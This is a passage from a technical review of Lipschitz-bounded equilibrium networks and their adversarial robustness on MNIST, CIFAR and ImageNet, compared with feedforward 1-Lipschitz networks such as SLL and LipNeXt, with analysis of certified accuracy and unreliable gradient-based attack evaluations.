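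Some of the differences in ordinary error are too small to interpret. The test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate of 2% means 200 mistakes, and chance would move that count by about 14 between test sets of this size. LBEN with γ = 5 made 22 fewer mistakes than LBEN without a preset bound. It also had a higher training error, as usually happens when a constraint reduces overfitting. Revay and colleagues describe a slight regularising effect, but one result per setting is weak evidence for it. Chance could also explain the 33 extra mistakes at γ = 1, but not the 241 at γ = 0.4.

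For γ of 1 or less, the steepest slope the attack found was between 86% and 93% of the bound. Lowering γ therefore reduced the networks' actual sensitivity as well as the bound. At γ = 5 the figure was 58%, so either the attack missed steeper slopes or the trained network was less sensitive than the bound allowed.

The SVHN experiment compares only two convolutional networks, each with a single layer of 40 channels. LBEN with γ = 2 had a higher ordinary error than monDEQ (22.75% versus 19.5%) but a lower error under attack (37% versus 40% at attack size 5, and 56% versus 72% at size 10). The steepest slope found was 0.8 for LBEN and 8.3 for monDEQ. The experiment did not include an LBEN without a preset bound, so it cannot separate the effect of γ from other differences, such as the solver.

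### A hundredfold smaller bound in NEMON

Jafarpour and colleagues first compared the well-posedness conditions without trying to lower the Lipschitz constant. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on MNIST for ten epochs and averaged each model's best accuracy over five runs. NEMON reached 97.72%, monDEQ 97.62%, and the model of El Ghaoui and colleagues, with ‖W‖∞ ≤ 0.95, 97.21%. NEMON's lead over monDEQ is equivalent to ten test images. The stricter norm condition lowered accuracy by about half a point, but longer training can matter nearly as much. The monDEQ in the LBEN experiments reached 97.96% after 40 epochs with only 80 units.

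They then added the penalty on the ℓ∞ bound. At λ = 10⁻⁵ the bound was a hundred times smaller, which made the network more robust to some attacks but not to others.

The image inversion attack lightens dark pixels and darkens light ones by a fixed amount, regardless of the network. NEMON was more robust to it than the other two models, and its advantage grew with λ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the network's own gradient, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Under this attack, the NEMONs with λ = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ were less robust than all the other models, including monDEQ and NEMON without a penalty. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps of the same kind, gave similar results. Under random noise, too, the network with λ = 10⁻⁵ seemed less robust than the one without a penalty. Robustness to FGSM improved only when λ was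 at least 10^(−2.5), or about 0.003, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell at those values.

A much smaller bound therefore coincided with less measured robustness, possibly because training can lower the bound without raising the ratio of margin to slope. Training can shrink all the scores, which also shrinks the margins, or it can bring the bound closer to the true sensitivity without reducing that sensitivity. Reporting the margins and steepest slopes for each λ would have shown which happened.

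The penalty worked better in a modified network. Jafarpour and colleagues replaced the direct path Dx with a constant vector and lowered the limit on μ∞(W) from 0.95 to 0.05. With λ = 10⁻⁴, this network was about as accurate as the same network without a penalty, and much more robust to FGSM attacks. Larger values of λ reduced both accuracy and robustness. The researchers made both changes to the network at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered.

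The NEMON paper compares convolutional NEMON and monDEQ networks with 81 channels after 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. NEMON has higher certified accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD attack, though the paper presents these results mainly as curves. The certified comparison overstates the difference because of how the paper converts monDEQ's ℓ2 bound.

Under FGSM attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.1, the paper reports 39% accuracy for NEMON without a penalty and 35% for monDEQ. Adding a penalty with λ = 10⁻⁴ lowered NEMON's accuracy on clean images to 66%, below both unpenalized NEMON and monDEQ. On this harder dataset, the penalty helped only against large perturbations, such as those of size 0.15, where penalized NEMON was 29% accurate and monDEQ 24%.

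### Steep networks that withstood the attack

In the LBEN experiments, the network with no condition on W had a slope of 239 somewhere, about 31 times the steepest slope found in monDEQ. Yet it made fewer errors than monDEQ under both attack sizes, and at size 10 it also made fewer than the LBENs with γ = 1 and γ = 0.8.

The feedforward networks in the same experiment showed a similar mismatch between slope and robustness. Revay and colleagues trained them with the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, using four strengths of regularisation. From the weakest to the strongest setting, the steepest slope found fell from 17.5 to 3.10, but error rose from 2.3% to 12.23% without an attack and from 59.4% to 78.4% at attack size 5.

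A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still resist an attack for several reasons. The constant measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any test image. The steep region may also be narrow. A slope of 239 over a distance of 0.01 changes a score by 2.39, whereas a slope of 7.75 over a distance of 5 changes it by almost 39. Finally, the network may have large margins.

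The attack may also have missed perturbations that change the prediction. Revay and colleagues used an ℓ2 version of FGSM, which computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves in that direction. This works well if the network is nearly linear over the whole distance. If the network's slope changes quickly, the best direction at the start may be poor a short distance away. Suppose the correct class leads by |x − 2| − 0.5 for a single input x. At x = 0 the lead is 1.5 and shrinks as x increases, so the attack increases x. A step of length 5 passes x = 2, where the lead is −0.5 and the prediction is wrong, and ends at x = 5, where the lead is 2.5 and the prediction is correct again.

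The size of the perturbations gives another reason for doubt. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical MNIST image has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so an attack of size 10 could erase most images. Any classifier assigns the blank image to a single class, so erasing images would make it misclassify most of those from the other nine classes, and its error would exceed 50%. The network with γ = 0.2 had only 42.6% error, so if the perturbations were measured on this scale, the attack must have missed many that work.

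This argument depends on the pixel scale, which Revay and colleagues do not state. If they divided the pixel values by the standard deviation, about 0.31, as is common for MNIST, an attack of size 10 would be only 3.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The measured error could then be close to the true error.

### Why attacks on equilibrium networks can mislead

Even a stronger gradient attack can fail on an equilibrium network because computing the gradient requires a second solver. In large networks, this solver is also iterative, and stopping it early can reverse the gradient's sign.

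Stopping the gradient iteration early can give a gradient with the wrong sign, as in a network with two ReLU units, z₁ = σ(0.9z₁ + x) and z₂ = σ(6x), and output y = z₁ − z₂. For positive x, the solution is z₁ = 10x and z₂ = 6x, so y = 4x, with slope 4. Plain iteration computes the first unit's slope as 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which converges to 10. After seven steps the sum is about 5.2, so the estimated slope of y is 5.2 − 6 = −0.8. An attacker who relied on this estimate to lower y would increase x, which raises y.

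The problem is worse if the forward solver has not found a fixed point either. The gradient formula assumes that z = σ(Wz + Ux + b) holds exactly, so for any other state it describes a function that the computer did not evaluate. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found an extreme case on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained equilibrium networks without any well-posedness condition against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. One network used at most eight solver steps for the prediction and seven for the gradient. The table shows its accuracy under different attacks.

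| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square attack | 5.95% |

The first PGD attack made the network slightly more accurate, a clear sign that its gradients were wrong. The unrolled gradient comes from differentiating through a few ordinary iterations that start where the solver stopped. The Square attack uses no gradients and instead changes square patches of the image at random, keeping the changes that help the attack. The network looked 80% accurate under a thousand steps of PGD, but it was correct on only about 6% of images when the attack did not depend on its gradient.

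The solver had not converged. At every step, the norm of the residual was more than 75% of the norm of the layer's output. Raising the limits to 18 and 20 steps fixed this. The two kinds of gradient then gave similar accuracies, 39.92% and 40.00%, and the Square attack became weaker than PGD, as expected when gradients are reliable. Training slowed from 28.3 to 22.3 images per second.

Yang and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty on the Jacobian up to eightfold, but the residuals remained large. In the network with the strongest penalty, the Jacobian's spectral radius (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) rose far above 1 during training.

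A second problem, even when the solver converges, is that an attack can target a different function from the one that makes the prediction. The solver passes through intermediate states, and a user can compute a prediction from any of them. Yang and colleagues tried predicting from an early state as a defence, with a network that used up to 50 steps for each solver. This raised ordinary accuracy from 73.5% to 87.0%, and accuracy under PGD aimed at the final state from about 37% to about 74%. But when they based the attack on gradients at intermediate states, accuracy fell to 12.4%.

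After choosing the defence that worked best against all their attacks, Yang and colleagues compared equilibrium networks with feedforward networks of similar size. The smaller equilibrium network kept 47.1% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for a ResNet-18, and the larger one kept 51.7%, compared with 52.2% for a wide residual network. An equilibrium network without adversarial training had 92.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD.

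That last result contradicts an early expectation that equilibrium networks would be naturally robust because their fixed points attract nearby states. Attraction returns the solver to the same fixed point after z is disturbed, but a change in x moves the fixed point itself, and attraction alone sets no useful limit on how far it moves.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, made the evaluation stricter. They computed gradients from each of eight solver states, with up to nine unrolled steps and two levels of damping, and reported the lowest accuracy over the resulting 144 attacks. These attacks lowered measured accuracy by 0.9 to 5.7 points more than PGD at the final state did. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.

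The choice of attack could reverse the conclusions. The new defence adjusts the input while the solver runs, to make the prediction more confident, and trains on randomly chosen solver states. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | With the new defence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at the final state | 50.55% | 54.91% |
| Strongest of the 144 attacks | 49.45% | 49.22% |
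| AutoAttack | 47.58% | 43.79% |

The defence seems to raise accuracy by more than four points under the first attack but lower it by almost four under the last. With TRADES, a different adversarial training loss, it still raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.3% to 51.5%. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 49.1%.

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) raises the same concern about earlier tests of equilibrium networks, including Wei and Kolter's, because those tests relied on approximate gradients. Exact gradients would remove one source of error. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) propose a network with exact gradients in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, although their aim is more stable training and fewer solver steps.

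LBEN and NEMON avoid the worst of these problems because their fixed points always exist. For LBEN on MNIST, Revay and colleagues also tightened the solver tolerance before evaluation. Their SVHN result is less secure because they computed the convolutional LBEN's gradients by forward–backward splitting with a fixed step size of 0.05. If m = 5, the value suggested by their choice of ε, this method is guaranteed to converge only while ‖I − W‖2 stays below about 14. They report that this norm grew during training, but not how large it became. If it passed the limit, inexact gradients could have weakened the attack and made LBEN look more robust than it was.

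The FGSM results for NEMON on CIFAR-10 also look too good. Without adversarial training, NEMON and monDEQ classified 39% and 35% of images correctly at a perturbation of 0.1, which is more than three times as large as 8/255 if the pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Under strong attacks at 8/255, the adversarially trained networks classified about half of the images correctly, and the network without adversarial training classified none correctly. Much of the apparent robustness of NEMON and monDEQ is probably due to the weakness of FGSM, which takes only a single gradient step.

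Neither the LBEN nor the NEMON experiments included an attack like Square, though it would have been a simple check. Certified accuracy would have been another check for LBEN. With γ = 0.2, any correct prediction with a margin above √2 × 0.2 × 5 ≈ 1.41 is safe from every attack of size 5, regardless of gradient quality. Revay and colleagues had the bound and the margins needed to compute certified accuracy, but reported only errors under attack.

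### When a bound starts to cost accuracy

The error rates without an attack do not have these problems, so the loss of accuracy in the LBEN table is more reliable than the gain in robustness. Rescaling the scores changes γ without changing any prediction, so the tighter bound does not rule out any classifier. The rise in error from 1.81% to 7.41% must therefore come from training.

The loss offers an explanation. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance d apart, and the network classifies both correctly with a margin of at least m. Between the first image and the second, the lead of the first class over the second has to change from at least m to at most −m, a change of at least 2m. The bound allows a change of at most √2·γd, so

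m ≤ γd/√2.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, two MNIST images are typically about 10 apart. The table shows the largest margin each γ allows at that distance, and the probability softmax assigns to the correct class if the other nine classes have equal logits.

| γ | Largest margin | Probability of the correct class | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | almost 100% | 1.81% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 99.2% | 2.36% |
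| 0.8 | 5.7 | 97.0% | 2.59% |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 65% | 4.44% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 31% | 7.41% |

The error starts to rise clearly once the bound is too tight to allow confident predictions. When γ is 1 or more, the loss on an easy image can fall almost to zero, so further training concentrates on the difficult images. At γ = 0.2, even a perfectly classified image keeps a large loss, so training continues to widen the margins of easy images, and the network has less sensitivity left for separating difficult ones. This would make typical images more robust and atypical ones more likely to be misclassified, which fits the measured results.

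If this explanation is right, a bound acts as a mild regulariser as long as it allows margins large enough to make the loss small, and reduces accuracy once it is too tight to allow them. The value of γ at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the distances between classes and on the scale of the scores in the loss. Multiplying the scores by 25 inside the loss should therefore remove both the drop in accuracy and the gain in robustness at γ = 0.2 relative to γ = 5.

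On SVHN, a Lipschitz bound of γ = 2 lowered accuracy by about three points, although the same bound would be loose on MNIST. Photographs of house numbers vary in colour, lighting and background, so two images can be far apart and still show the same digit. Short training may also have contributed. Revay and colleagues trained for only five epochs, so their schedule, which lowered the learning rate every ten epochs, never took effect.

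Requiring any finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs might itself reduce accuracy, and changing γ would not reveal this. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that equilibrium networks can represent more functions if their outputs only need to be locally Lipschitz. The MNIST results show no sign of a loss in accuracy, since the network with no condition on W had an error of 2.08% and the LBEN without a preset bound had an error of 2.03%. Chance could hide a small difference, and a task on which the unconstrained network is clearly more accurate would be a better test.

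## Equilibrium networks compared with feedforward Lipschitz networks

Most networks with a Lipschitz bound chosen in advance are feedforward. Each layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is also at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Computing this radius takes one forward pass and doesn't require solving for a fixed point.

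The same multiplication gives very loose bounds for conventionally trained networks. The bound is tight only if the layers nearly preserve the length of a change. If ten layers each shrink every change to 80% of its length, the true Lipschitz constant is about 0.11. The certificate still divides by 1, so the certified radius is about nine times smaller than it could be.

### Layers that preserve length

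Dividing a weight matrix by its norm gives it a norm of 1, but the matrix may still shrink input changes in most directions. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so many designs build one from free variables. The Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. Almost orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of a free matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and training tends to make these matrices nearly orthogonal.

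These constructions slow training, and the extra work often grows with the cube of the number of channels. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) point out in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that most of this extra work disappears at test time, because the network can store the finished matrices.

ReLU also loses length, since it discards negative values. Many of these networks therefore use MaxMin, which sorts the hidden values in pairs. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) keeps ReLU and adds a direct path around it:

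h(x) = x − 2GT⁻¹σ(Gᵀx + b).

Here T is a positive diagonal matrix for which T − GᵀG has no negative eigenvalue. Let δ be a change in x and s the resulting change in the output of σ. Then

‖δ − 2GT⁻¹s‖² = ‖δ‖² − 4δᵀGT⁻¹s + 4sᵀT⁻¹GᵀGT⁻¹s.

The slope restriction makes δᵀGT⁻¹s at least sᵀT⁻¹s, and the condition on T makes the last product, before its factor of 4, at most sᵀT⁻¹s. The last two terms therefore sum to at most zero, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With G = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, which preserves the distance between any two inputs on the same side of zero.

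### Rewriting them as LBENs

Any feedforward network can be written in the form of the equilibrium equation, but certification also requires the conversion to preserve the Lipschitz bound. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that SLL, AOL and two related kinds of feedforward network, as well as monDEQ, can be rewritten as LBENs with exactly the same bound.

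For monDEQ, they use the same Λ that recovered its bound from the LBEN condition earlier. If C = I and ‖U‖ ≤ m, that bound, ‖U‖/m, is at most 1. With Λ = I/‖U‖ and γ = 1, the matrix in the LBEN condition becomes

(2m/‖U‖ − 1)I + (2/‖U‖)AᵀA − UUᵀ/‖U‖².

The coefficient of I is at least 1, and the last term subtracts at most 1 in any direction, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. It may have a zero eigenvalue, but the original LBEN condition requires a positive definite matrix. Havens and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz bound needs only a matrix without negative eigenvalues, provided that the network is already known to be well-posed, as every monDEQ is.

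The LBEN formula gives the monDEQ's W if we choose V so that VᵀV is half the matrix above and set K = (Bᵀ − B)/‖U‖ and ε = 0. The terms with UUᵀ then cancel, leaving (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

For a single SLL layer, let the hidden state contain both the input and the output of σ, so z = (x, s) with s = σ(Gᵀx + b). The first part uses the identity as its activation, which has slope 1 and is therefore allowed. W then has block rows (0, 0) and (Gᵀ, 0), and the output matrix is C = (I, −2GT⁻¹). With Λ = diag(I, 2T⁻¹) and γ = 1, everything in the LBEN matrix cancels except the lower-right block,

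4(T⁻¹ − T⁻¹GᵀGT⁻¹),

which has no negative eigenvalue because of the condition on T. In a deeper network, each layer receives x minus the corrections from all earlier layers. W then has more blocks below the diagonal, but the same cancellation takes place.

Setting ε to zero can remove the guarantee of well-posedness, which matters if training continues after the conversion. For example, for two SLL layers in one equation with G = T = 1, W has rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, −2, 0), and Λ = diag(1, 2, 2). The matrix 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ then has two equal rows, so it is not positive definite, and this Λ cannot be used to prove well-posedness. The converted network still has a unique solution because W is triangular, but further training can introduce feedback. A small positive ε would restore the guarantee but change the network slightly.

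### Starting LBEN from a trained network

The theorem suggests training a feedforward network first, converting it to an equilibrium network, and continuing training from there. Havens and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. Their SLL network had four convolutional layers of 8 channels and two fully connected layers of 512 units. They converted it into a chain of LBEN blocks and fine-tuned it for 40 epochs with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷. For comparison, they trained an LBEN from random weights. On MNIST they started from a monDEQ with a bound of 1 instead.

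The last four columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 65.4% | 55.5% | 45.8% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from scratch | 45.1% | 36.1% | 27.7% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from SLL | 65.5% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 39.8% | 28.8% | 20.7% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
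| CIFAR-100, LBEN from scratch | 29.2% | 17.6% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, LBEN from SLL | 40.3% | 29.1% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, monDEQ | 88.6% | 88.6% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, LBEN from monDEQ | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 73.1% |

The result from Havens and colleagues was a large advance for equilibrium networks. They estimate from an earlier graph that a monDEQ had certified only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.01, about a fourteenth of 36/255. Their result also narrows the gap to randomised smoothing, which Gao and colleagues used to certify 62% of images at 36/255.

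The gain over the SLL network itself is much smaller, at 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100 at 36/255. Havens and colleagues attribute it to LBEN's greater expressive power, but the converted network also had 40 more epochs of training. Giving the SLL network the same extra epochs would show how much of the gain comes from feedback. The converted network may have had little feedback, because with an optimiser such as Adam, whose steps are about as large as the learning rate, 40 epochs of 400 batches would move each free variable by at most about 0.0016.

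The MNIST figures are harder to interpret. Each network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 equals its clean accuracy, yet it drops by about two or three points at the next radius. One of the repeated numbers may be a copying error. Havens and colleagues also left out an LBEN trained from scratch, saying that LBEN already does reasonably well on MNIST. The fully connected LBEN of Revay and colleagues reached 97.6% accuracy with γ = 1, well above the 92.7% here, although a different pixel scale could make its bound effectively looser.

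### Why training from scratch did worse

On CIFAR-10, the LBEN trained from scratch had a certified accuracy 19 points lower than the SLL network at radius 36/255. LBEN can represent every SLL network with the same Lipschitz bound, so the gap must come from the training or from the layout of this particular network.

Havens and colleagues offer two explanations: neural networks depend heavily on their starting weights, and convolutional layers build in useful assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because the SLL network supplies both trained starting weights and a convolutional layout. Converting an SLL network with random weights and training the resulting LBEN in full would keep the layout but remove the trained starting weights.

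The layout is a problem because the conversion involves a square root. V must satisfy an equation for VᵀV, and the square root of a convolution with a small kernel usually has a kernel as large as the image. A 3 × 3 kernel has 9 weights for each pair of channels, whereas a 32 × 32 kernel has 1,024. An LBEN with image-sized kernels must learn from the data that distant pixels usually matter less. To keep the kernels small during fine-tuning, Havens and colleagues penalized the absolute values of the kernels' outer weights. They report no run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

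Networks with large kernels can still reach good accuracy. Brau and colleagues note that feedforward designs which constrain each frequency separately, such as the Cayley transform, also produce kernels as large as the image. A Cayley network with 21 million parameters certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. The free variables in a Cayley layer are small kernels, and only the matrix built from them is large. LBEN would have the same advantage when training from scratch if V and K were small kernels, as A and B are in monDEQ, but the formula could then no longer reproduce every SLL network exactly.

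Havens and colleagues kept the SLL network small because the solver adds further computation. They found that γ = 1 gave the best certified accuracy and suspect this is because convolutional designs for that bound are mature. Another possible reason is the scale of the loss, since γ acts like the loss's temperature.

### The best feedforward results

Feedforward Lipschitz networks have improved considerably since then. The most accurate ones with available results are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel and multiplies by further orthogonal matrices. It then takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. The shifts replace convolutions. Without any shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

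LipNeXt's optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by an orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, instead of adding a correction. Because each step is small, a few terms of the exponential's series are enough. Once per epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so that rounding and truncation errors cannot build up.

The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The feedforward networks' figures come from LipNeXt's comparison. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues, and "generated data" means training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

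| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN from SLL | not given | 65.5% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 38.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
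| BRONet, generated data | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At 36/255, the best feedforward network's certified accuracy is 25.5 points higher than the best LBEN's. Judging by the rows in between, about 8.6 points come from a much larger SLL network, 8.4 from newer designs and losses, and 8.5 from generated data combined with a further doubling in size. This split is rough because different groups trained the networks in different ways. But none of the three steps involves a choice between feedforward and equilibrium networks, and most of them could in principle be applied to both.

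On CIFAR-100, the gap at 36/255 is similar, with LBEN at 29.1% and LipNeXt at 44.1% without generated data and 55.2% with it. The 55.2% figure looks high because LipNeXt then drops 16 points to 39.2% at 72/255, while BRONet with generated data drops only 11 points over the same interval.

Generated data help because large Lipschitz networks overfit. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without extra data, its accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy began to fall. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

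Better losses could also help LBEN. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network is too limited to give every training image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore rewards an image less as its margin grows, which leaves more of the network's limited sensitivity for the others. This loss addresses a problem that LBEN seems to have at a small γ, when easy images keep a large loss. Logit annealing uses only the scores, so it would work with an equilibrium network without changes to the solver.

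LBEN could represent most of LipNeXt, though showing this takes a short calculation that goes slightly beyond the published theorem. The absolute value is an SLL layer with its sign reversed, because |x| = −(x − 2·ReLU(x)). Multiplying G by an orthogonal matrix leaves GᵀG unchanged, so the SLL layers can absorb all the orthogonal matrices and shifts. Everything up to the final pooling step is then an LBEN with γ = 1. The same argument covers MaxMin, because Hu and colleagues show that it equals an absolute value between two orthogonal matrices.

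This conversion is impractical because the resulting network would be too large. The smaller LipNeXt has 64 million parameters and 32 blocks with 1,024 channels each. Combining the blocks into one equilibrium equation gives 32,768 channels and more than a billion pairs of channels, each with its own kernel of weights. A chain of separate LBEN blocks would avoid most of this growth but would need a solver in every block.

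It is also unclear how much feedback could add. According to Brau and colleagues, feedforward 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded set. Feedback therefore cannot extend the range of such functions that a network can approximate, although it might represent some of them with fewer parameters. It is not known whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier.

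### From small images to ImageNet

Feedforward Lipschitz networks now have certificates for full ImageNet. Without generated data, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. A second LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% accuracy and certified 22.4% of images at that radius. Randomised smoothing certified 33% for an equilibrium network at the same radius, but only with a probabilistic guarantee.

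The large LipNeXt networks train in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether the bound holds then depends on rounding throughout the computation. Each block multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, so a network with 32 blocks uses 96. If every matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the Lipschitz bound would be about 1.10 and the true certified radii would be 9% smaller. An equilibrium network must also account for solver error.

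No equilibrium network seems to have a published Lipschitz certificate for Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet. Havens and colleagues say that kernel size is the obstacle to Tiny ImageNet. A kernel as large as the image has 4,096 weights per pair of channels for a 64 × 64 image and 50,176 for a 224 × 224 image.

*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) modifies MDEQ, the multi-resolution network that Gao and colleagues smoothed. The modified network runs on ImageNet and has a proven bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of one pass through the layer with respect to the hidden state. If L is below 1, the layer is a contraction and the network is well-posed. The paper does not bound the effect of the image on the output, and it reports no certified accuracy.

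The main obstacle in the original MDEQ was group normalisation, which divides hidden values by their standard deviation. When the values are nearly equal, this division can magnify a change by a factor of about 300. Sato and Iiduka subtract the mean but skip the division. They also limit the norms of the convolutions, replace sums of two paths with weighted averages, and reduce the slope of ReLU to a value a, which they vary to set L.

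| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Solver steps at test time | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MDEQ | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10, L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33 |
| CIFAR-10, L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75 |
| ImageNet, MDEQ | 61.83% | 14.0 | 1 |
| ImageNet, L = 0.794 | 62.86% | 13.3 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet, L = 0.026 | 60.89% | 2.0 | 1.42 |

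The ImageNet comparison somewhat favours the new network, because the solver stopped after at most 14 steps, whereas MDEQ normally uses 22 to 30. Removing the limit on the convolutions raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.86% to 64.21% and reduced the solver steps from 13.3 to 7.7, even though the convergence proof no longer applied, so the solver can evidently converge quickly without a proven contraction.

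The accuracies suggest that requiring a unique fixed point reduces accuracy only slightly. Even at L = 0.03, the CIFAR-10 network is 25 points more accurate than the best LBEN with γ = 1, whose bound covers the entire map from image to scores. The two networks also differ in size and architecture, so the bound may not explain the whole gap. At L = 0.03, iterating to equilibrium also changes the state little after the first pass, since one pass from z = 0 already brings the state to within a distance of 3% of the fixed point's norm from the fixed point.

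A bound on L gives one part of a certificate, the factor 1/(1 − L) from Lim's lemma. This factor is about 4.9 for the ImageNet network with L = 0.794 and 1.03 for the one with L = 0.026. A full certificate would also need bounds on how sensitive the layer is to the image and how sensitive the scores are to the fixed point. For the certified radius to be useful, training would also have to produce large enough margins.
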